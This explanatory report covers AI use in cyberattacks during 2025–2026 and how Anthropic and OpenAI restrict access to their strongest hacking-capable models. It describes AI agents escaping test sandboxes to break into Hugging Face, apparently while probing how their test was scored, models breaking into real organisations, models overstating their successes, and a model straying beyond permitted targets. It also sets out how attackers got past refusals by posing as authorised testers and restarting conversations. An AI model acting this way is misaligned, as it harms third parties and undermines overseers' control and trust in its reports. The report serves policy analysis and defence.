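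Sonnet 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, with a time horizon of only 16 minutes on the AI Security Institute's tasks. It was enough for Aur0ra because a person strung short tasks together, typing brief orders such as "Find any working passwords" and choosing what to do next.

Other criminals gave AI more of the work. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. After breaking into one software supplier, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 of the supplier's corporate customers. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of it. In another attack, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including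 millions of payment card records. Anthropic's account is the only source for how much of the work AI did.

The fear that AI will make weak attackers strong depends mainly on what people with little skill can do with it. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but left some serious flaws in his own work. Anthropic reports that a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. The activist also used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it.

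Google announced in May 2026 that criminals, too, had a zero-day exploit made with AI. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step that often involves a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit worked only with a valid password. Google inferred the AI's role from the script's textbook formatting, long explanations and invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw, although Google has high confidence in both. The gang planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the gang's own errors probably hindered the plan. The tool's maker has since issued a patch.

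By the autumn, criminals could download ARTEX, a free tool that connects to a language model of the user's choice and directs a team of AI agents through an attack. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tool's developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it from the internet in October 2026. Copies are still in circulation.

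The FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that attackers had used the tool since at least August, and that some had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security firm CrowdStrike claims that a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

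### When a developer's own models attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that they used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

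Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their own models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic were legitimate holders of their models, which nobody had stolen, but they had set the models hacking tasks and failed to keep them away from real targets. Holders can also lose control through theft, as the US National Security Agency did with its EternalBlue exploit. OpenAI did not notice for several days what its own agents had done, although developers are supposed to be good holders because they can monitor their models. The company later changed its release policy. California sued OpenAI over the breach in November. OpenAI rejected the allegations and said it had investigated the incident and strengthened its security.

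### Ordinary models and restricted ones

The attackers that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no attacks among these that used its top models, Mythos and Fable. It describes a Russian-speaking gang that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. The gang tried more than a dozen routes without success. Some people did use Mythos Preview without authorisation, but Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on the model.

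Anthropic's report is some evidence that restricting Mythos kept it from attackers, though Anthropic imposed the restriction itself. The report also shows how much attackers can do without Mythos. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran ordinary Claude models around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. But none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely new technique. An attacker with a stolen administrator password can log in without an exploit, so a model that writes better exploits adds little.

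Attackers got past the safeguards on ordinary models by claiming that they were carrying out authorised security tests. GTG-1002 and Aur0ra both did this. So did a criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 to extort at least 17 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). Cursor's agent refused Aur0ra a few times, but the hacker usually got past the refusal by starting a new conversation and repeating the claim. Real security testers make the same requests, so a model cannot tell them from attackers by the wording alone.

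Even if developers checked who their customers are, attackers could still use stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the real owners'. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 in a day for some victims and reached $1 million in the worst cases.

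Other attackers avoid American developers' models altogether. The FBI says Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems that analysts examined. They are cheap and capable, and they did not visibly resist requests presented as security testing.

### Whether attacks have increased

Aggregate figures suggest more activity but do not measure the harm it caused. According to NTN24, Google reported in November 2026 that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, and then to 22 in August.

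Disclosures also rise when defenders find more flaws, as they did at the firms in Project Glasswing, where Mosk saw no change in the number of exploited flaws. The August jump is more suggestive, but it is only one month, and a single busy group or better detection can greatly change such small numbers. Ransomware counts and insurance claims would measure harm more directly, but a rise in them would not show that AI was responsible, because victims seldom learn which tools the attacker used.

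The clearest change is that attacks now come sooner after a patch. In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November it reported finding such a system, exploit_agent, on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims. Without human involvement, exploit_agent compares popular web programs before and after each patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers' agents now write and launch exploits within hours of a patch.

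Suppose attackers used to need five days to turn a patch into an exploit and now need six hours. A hospital that takes two weeks to install patches used to be exposed for nine days and is now exposed for almost fourteen. A bank that takes three days used to be safe, but is now exposed for most of that time, so patching promptly no longer keeps it safe.

These systems still have limits. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished them from attacks autonomous at every stage, and that they leave traces that make some operations easier to detect. That is a bigger drawback for spies than for criminals. AI also creates work for defenders in cruder ways. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most probably written by AI. NTN24 reports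 that defenders had to check or dismiss these while looking for real attacks.

### Missing attackers and exaggerated machines

The public cases probably leave out the most skilled attackers. Investigators learned about Aur0ra and exploit_agent because somebody had left a server exposed, a mistake a good intelligence service would try hard to avoid. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. A state that runs a model on its own computers leaves no records with any AI company, and if it enters a network through an unknown flaw, the victim may not notice for years. The lack of publicly known attacks using a Mythos-class model is therefore weak evidence that no state has carried one out.

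Larger datasets have the same problem. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them used AI to write malware and other attack tools. This figure covers only users Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how common such attacks are or how many succeeded.

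The same records may make the AI's contribution look larger than it was. A chat log contains every command the model ran but omits the attacker's experience, planning and earlier failures. Models also overstate their own success, as Claude did for GTG-1002. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems but could not verify the agents' claims about what they achieved elsewhere.

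Official reports can contain mistakes too. The FBI's alert at first said that attackers who compromised a backup service had accessed the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. A later version, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces, mentions only attempted sign-ins. Security companies also have a commercial reason to emphasise AI. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) advertised the company's AI defence product on the same day that Google published its report on autonomous attacks. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily using new methods.

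Some people blame AI without evidence. The FBI published its ARTEX alert in November 2026, during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX, AI or a cyberattack, and that technical problems had caused several of them.

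## Project Glasswing, where a company chose the defenders

Most attackers in the public cases used ordinary models. Anthropic had kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release since 7 April 2026. It said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave organisations it had picked a head start on fixing vulnerabilities.

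Anthropic had talked to American officials about the model, but it made the decision itself. It presented the restriction as temporary. In June it predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Glasswing's value therefore depends mostly on how many flaws people could fix, and how many users could install the fixes, before that happened.

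### Who got in and on what terms

At the launch Anthropic named eleven partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50.

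Reports differ on how far the programme grew. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to give 120 companies access, about 70 more than already had it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, which expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* gives 150 as the total in its headline, but its text correctly gives 150 as the number of newcomers. The total of 200 includes invited organisations that might not have had access yet, because each newcomer first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

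Anthropic looked for software that many people depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. The June round also added more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered poorly. The small company in the hospital example would probably not have qualified in either round. Its customers would have gained safer operating systems and browsers, but nobody would have searched the scan program for flaws.

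Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code. They could also test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage attacks on their own networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one, which cost just under $20,000. Afterwards partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

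The partners had to share information and best practices only "to the extent they're able", and a partner that found a flaw in its own product could decide what to tell the others. Anthropic set itself firmer rules. It promised a public report within 90 days and published its first results after 45 days. For flaws it finds in other people's open-source software, it follows the industry convention and publishes details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

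### What happened to the flaws

Accounts of Glasswing's results usually rely on two figures. In May Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In September Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that only about 10 percent of the project's findings had been disclosed and under 1 percent fixed. Because these figures describe different software, they don't show that the partners fixed fewer than 100 of their 10,000 flaws.

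The partners found the 10,000 flaws in their own products, an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000, of which 400 were serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It withheld details, arguing that they would put users at risk until the patches were widespread, so outsiders cannot check the total.

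Partners appear to have fixed many of the flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 it announced in April, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. It is harder to say how much harm this prevented. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws. At that rate, they would have exploited 500 to 600 of the 10,000.

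Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted different flaws, those in the open-source projects that Anthropic had largely scanned itself. He started from 26,153 findings, which included every flaw the model suspected, most of them unchecked by a person. Of these, 2,736 appeared in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and 202 were marked there as fixed. If Anthropic had run the model for longer and doubled the number of findings, the share fixed would have halved even with the same number of fixes. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, or 1.6 percent of the findings, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

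Anthropic has since updated the dashboard. The table compares the open-source figures for late May with those published on 2 November, using the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Late May | 2 November | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Findings that people examined, almost always at outside security firms |
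| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | Real flaws, including known ones and ones the maintainer will not fix |
| Disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers, including unreviewed ones |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knows of a patch |
| Installed | no figure | no figure | Machines that run the patched version |

Patches as a share of disclosed flaws, the best measure of repair here, rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November. But the number of flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. Maintainers know about the rest but haven't fixed them, and an attacker with a good model could find them.

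Nobody has published how many users installed the 629 patches, so the dashboard cannot show how many machines became safer.

Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, which suggests that the model is good at telling real flaws from imaginary ones. It is worse at judging how severe they are. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Help Net Security reports that of eight flaws the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring. One of the eight was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, and Anthropic's dashboard now lists that flaw as low severity.

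In April, Anthropic had reported much closer agreement on severity, but that was agreement with reviewers it had hired. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so their ratings are probably more reliable. Flaws rated too severe also waste maintainers' time, because they have to treat each one as urgent until they have checked it.

### Why people became the bottleneck

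To fully review a finding, someone at one of six outside firms, or occasionally at Anthropic, reproduces the problem and rates its severity again. The reviewers then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainer. Between late May and early November, people reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the models produced about 91 new ones. At that pace of review, the findings still waiting in November would take more than three years to get through, even if the models stopped searching.

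Findings wait to be reported as well as reviewed. By November, people had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many more that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

Delay is risky even when nobody attacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Others had evidently found the same flaws independently, and an attacker could have too.

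The maintainers then have to write and test a patch. A model can propose the missing length check in the hospital example, but somebody who knows the program has to make sure the new check does not reject files from an old scanner and that the same mistake does not occur elsewhere. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other sources, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

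Companies patch flaws faster when the code is their own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with an ordinary model, Claude Opus 4.7. They did not have to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real or wait for an unpaid volunteer to find time to fix it. This suggests that patching shared software is limited less by the difficulty of writing fixes than by the time and attention of the people responsible for it.

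Most of the help has been computing time. In August, Anthropic announced a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits can pay for a model to draft patches or sort reports, but not for a maintainer's living costs. The Atlantic Council describes more direct help from the Linux Foundation, which in March 2026 announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers assess the reports they receive and fix the flaws.

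### OSS Scanner sends reports without review

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives participating open-source projects free periodic scans by its strongest models, including Mythos. The reports go straight to the maintainers instead of passing through Anthropic's reviewers first. They explain each flaw, give steps to reproduce it and, where possible, propose a fix. The service helps more defenders without widening access to the models, because maintainers receive only the findings.

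Anthropic had been moving in this direction for months, because some maintainers had asked for everything the model found. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that the company had already sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports by October. The November dashboard counts 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates of its own findings and some reports it had withdrawn. The remaining reports make up 63 percent of everything it has disclosed.

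Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of an early version of the scanner. Professional security testers checked 97 findings, across 48 projects, that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling". He considered Anthropic's raw reports as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He said an attached exploit helps most because an engineer can run it and see at once whether the flaw is real.

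If the accuracy holds up, outside review of every report adds little, and skipping it could save weeks. Maintainers still have to judge severity, where the model is weakest, and write the patch. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. Projects with one exhausted volunteer are the least likely to benefit, though their software may be just as widely used. Projects had submitted 116 applications by the launch, and Anthropic decides on each one individually.

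The service also does not start the usual 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates the finding. This is fair to maintainers, who should not face a public deadline over a report that may be false. But a deadline pushes slow maintainers to act, and without one a real flaw could remain unfixed indefinitely.

Anthropic plans another addition that would reduce the number of reports. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how the company had Claude search 25 large projects for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. In OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, people who had not yet logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The maintainers changed this in a later version. Closing off such code protects users from all the flaws in it, including undiscovered ones.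 If software contains far more flaws than anyone can patch one by one, this could achieve more than faster reporting.

### The users who got in on launch day

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. The members met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they collected information about unreleased AI models.

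Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, describes how the group gained access to the model. One member already had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group then needed no clever exploit or AI model, because it could guess the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. It had learned the naming pattern from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training services to AI developers.

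Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread further. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source. The group said it acted out of curiosity. It still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the launch, so a criminal group with the same access would have had two weeks to look for flaws.

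The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a contractor's. Anthropic could choose its partners carefully, but it depended on how each partner and contractor handled passwords, staff and departing employees. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

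Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose each organisation has a 2 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak in a given year is 64 percent with 50 organisations and 98 percent with 200. Including water companies and hospitals protects more people, but it also gives the model to organisations with smaller security teams.

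Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have the model if a Discord group could get it. He offered no evidence, and the incident doesn't establish this. The group used Mythos Preview on computers that other people controlled. Nobody has reported that it copied the weights, which would have let it run the model indefinitely. Anthropic can end access through a contractor once it notices, so such a leak does less harm than a theft of weights. The main lesson for Glasswing is that Anthropic can't rely on its list of approved partners to know who can use the model. It has to monitor the use itself, including use through contractors' accounts.

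### A private company as gatekeeper

The best argument for letting Anthropic choose is that it could act quickly. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it, and Mozilla's 271 fixes came two weeks after the announcement. A public authority would first have needed rules, staff and probably a new law. Even critics such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, his co-author in Schneier on Security, expect regulation to require long consultation. If rivals were only months behind, waiting for a public authority would have used up much of the head start before anyone received access.

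Just Security adds that this approach suits hacking better than it would most other dangerous capabilities, because defenders can use the same skill to repair software. But it argues that restriction "only buys time" and that Glasswing leaves too much to companies' judgement.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for what it did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the launch "fear-based marketing", but he runs a competitor that was holding back a model of its own. Anthropic's business ties to four of its launch partners are a more concrete reason for suspicion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos through their cloud services, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions deals under which Amazon, Google and Broadcom are to provide Anthropic with more computing capacity. However, these companies also make software and chips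 that billions of people use, and a neutral body would probably have chosen most of them too. Even if the list was sensible, the conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check it.

The advantage for large firms may last longer than the head start. Just Security expects that schools, hospitals and utilities without access could move to cloud services run by the few companies that have it. They might well be safer there, but they would also depend more on those companies, and a flaw in one service would affect many more of them at once. Smaller security firms also lose out, because their competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could work with the model months earlier.

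Schneier and Lie wrote that Anthropic was apparently trying to act responsibly, but that the public had seen only "a highlight reel" of successes. Outsiders could not tell whether the published cases were typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Schneier and Lie called for funded access for researchers, independent audits coordinated between countries, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. They also objected in principle to a company deciding alone whose infrastructure gets defended first, when the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say.

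Anthropic has met some of these demands without replying to the essay directly. Its May update reported that about 90 percent of reviewed findings were real. This partly answers the question about false alarms, but only for the findings Anthropic chose to send for review. The June expansion added hospitals' suppliers and utilities, which Schneier and Lie had worried about. Anthropic also runs a programme that gives outside researchers access to its models.

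Anthropic's most interesting response is its ledger of findings. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before the details, as it did for its unnamed browser attack, so outsiders can later check that the details have not changed. The fingerprint does not show whether the flaw was serious or whether anyone fixed it.

Garrity's work shows that the published ledger is useful but falls far short of an audit. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten undisclosed findings already past Anthropic's own 90-day limit. By September, the company's lists gave different totals even for official identifiers. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's accuracy figures because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it merely edits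 the details and issues a new fingerprint. An auditor with access to the records could have settled the question quickly, but Garrity had to guess. He also has a commercial interest, because VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his counts.

Similar complaints have come from Congress. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests, the company told Congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) wrote that nobody outside Anthropic could check that claim while the company withheld the logs.

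Government officials also influenced Anthropic's choice of who could defend themselves with the model. According to the Wall Street Journal, they opposed the spring expansion partly because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the company answered that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing new partners with the government. Five weeks later it added about 150 organisations, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others. Because officials exerted their influence through private talks, without a published rule or a way for a rejected organisation to appeal, their involvement was not enough to make the choice publicly accountable.

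At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be the ideal place for such work in the medium term. In October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, in which the company itself decides which security professionals get fewer restrictions.

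## Access for verified users at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, before Project Glasswing existed, researchers proposed that AI developers decide who gets a model by weighing how well it can carry out cyberattacks against how much good each user could do with it. To rate the model, they used a scale from the AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no hacking skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at staying hidden and 5 at finding flaws should be treated as a 5.

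The score points to one of three approaches. Promote Access is for weak models, which the developer releases openly or encourages defenders to adopt. Manage Access is for stronger models and gives users different levels of capability depending on who they are. Deny by Default is for models that could, for example, give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. The owner would give such a model only to a few chosen defenders, or might keep it and run test attacks for other organisations.

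The researchers judge users by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how many people and businesses depend on the organisation. Maturity is whether it can keep the model secure and has the staff to use it. Makers of operating systems score high on both and come first. Many water and power companies also come first, but while they are critical, they are short of skilled staff and need extra help. Independent security researchers come next because finding flaws can protect everyone.

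Everyone admitted should also have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents. This baseline conflicts with the order of priority, because the water company that most needs help is also the most likely to fall short of it.

Anthropic's Glasswing was close to Deny by Default. OpenAI began similarly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Both companies have since moved towards Manage Access, where users they don't already know can apply.

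### Applying to Daybreak

OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the programme had three levels in June 2026: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attack testing. In August OpenAI reorganised the two upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

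An individual applicant must be an adult, have a paid account and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to log in, and turns off login by password or text-message code. An organisation may have to describe its security work and the accounts it will use, and supply evidence that it can be trusted. OpenAI then decides, and completing the steps or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

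Much of this protects approved accounts from thieves, which matters because the French-speaking activist ran a campaign using stolen access keys. Even after approval, the looser safeguards stay off until someone turns them on, and an organisation can limit them to particular staff.

The identity check has not always been strict. Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and hunts for software flaws as a hobby, joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz gave GPT-5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as bad. Within two hours, the model found one that could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it, and the maintainers issued a patch. A criminal with a valid driver's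 licence might have found the same flaw and kept it secret.

### What Blue and Red unlock

The current rules, from OpenAI's guide for applicants, are as follows.

| Access | Who can get it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra |
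| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra as well, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

In August OpenAI said that individuals could apply for Red too. It has since stopped accepting individual applications, though a few individuals may have access as exceptions.

OpenAI screens requests with filters outside its models and also trains the models themselves to refuse some requests. At launch, Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals in place. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

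OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the second layer matters. The company gave its models advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, up from 57.3 percent for its predecessor.

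These figures measure willingness to help with work that OpenAI reserves for Red. They are weak evidence of how useful Blue is for reviewing code or analysing malware. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not consistently more skilled than Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, it was better at exploiting known flaws on ExploitGym, but Sol scored higher at finding and writing up flaws, and on ExploitBench at the standard step limit. For that generation of models, the main benefit of Red was fewer refusals.

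### What the Critical label changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two levels that trigger special precautions. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

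The framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. It also requires them during development for a Critical model, which could do damage while still inside the company. OpenAI's agents did this kind of damage when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity, and Astra was its first model rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in tests, but OpenAI had by then said only that it could not rule out such abilities. The company also halted Astra's development for a little over two weeks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* links that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the Critical rating was probably not the only reason.

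OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The rating mainly changed who could loosen the safeguards. A Blue user can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but on Astra has the same safeguards as any other customer. The same restriction applies to several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so Blue currently has an advantage over ordinary access only on older models. OpenAI says it is working on extending looser access to Blue.

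A model can therefore be "Critical" and still be available to the public. Ordinary customers use Astra every day, and OpenAI relies on filters and refusals to keep them from the model's most dangerous skills. If somebody finds a reliable way around these safeguards, anyone with an account could use skills now limited to a few vetted organisations.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the monitoring of its users

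On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research and also rated Critical. Selected Red customers got access first. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users and reports that OpenAI plans to give all approved Red customers access within weeks.

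This model appears to be more skilled as well as more willing to help. It scored 48.5 percent on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, against 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The company used it to find 81 new flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Reports differ on what happened to these flaws. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the owners had patched them all, while International Business Times mentions 304 critical findings that OpenAI sent to maintainers with proposed patches. Outsiders have verified little of this so far.

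The added capability comes with stricter access conditions. By default, requests from customers' software must come from approved networks, so a stolen access key won't work on a thief's own computer. OpenAI also added stronger identity checks, monitoring for cyber tasks, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services.

OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the systems a user names. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside the permitted targets in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Vetting customers cannot prevent these incidents, because the model can stray even when the customer is honest.

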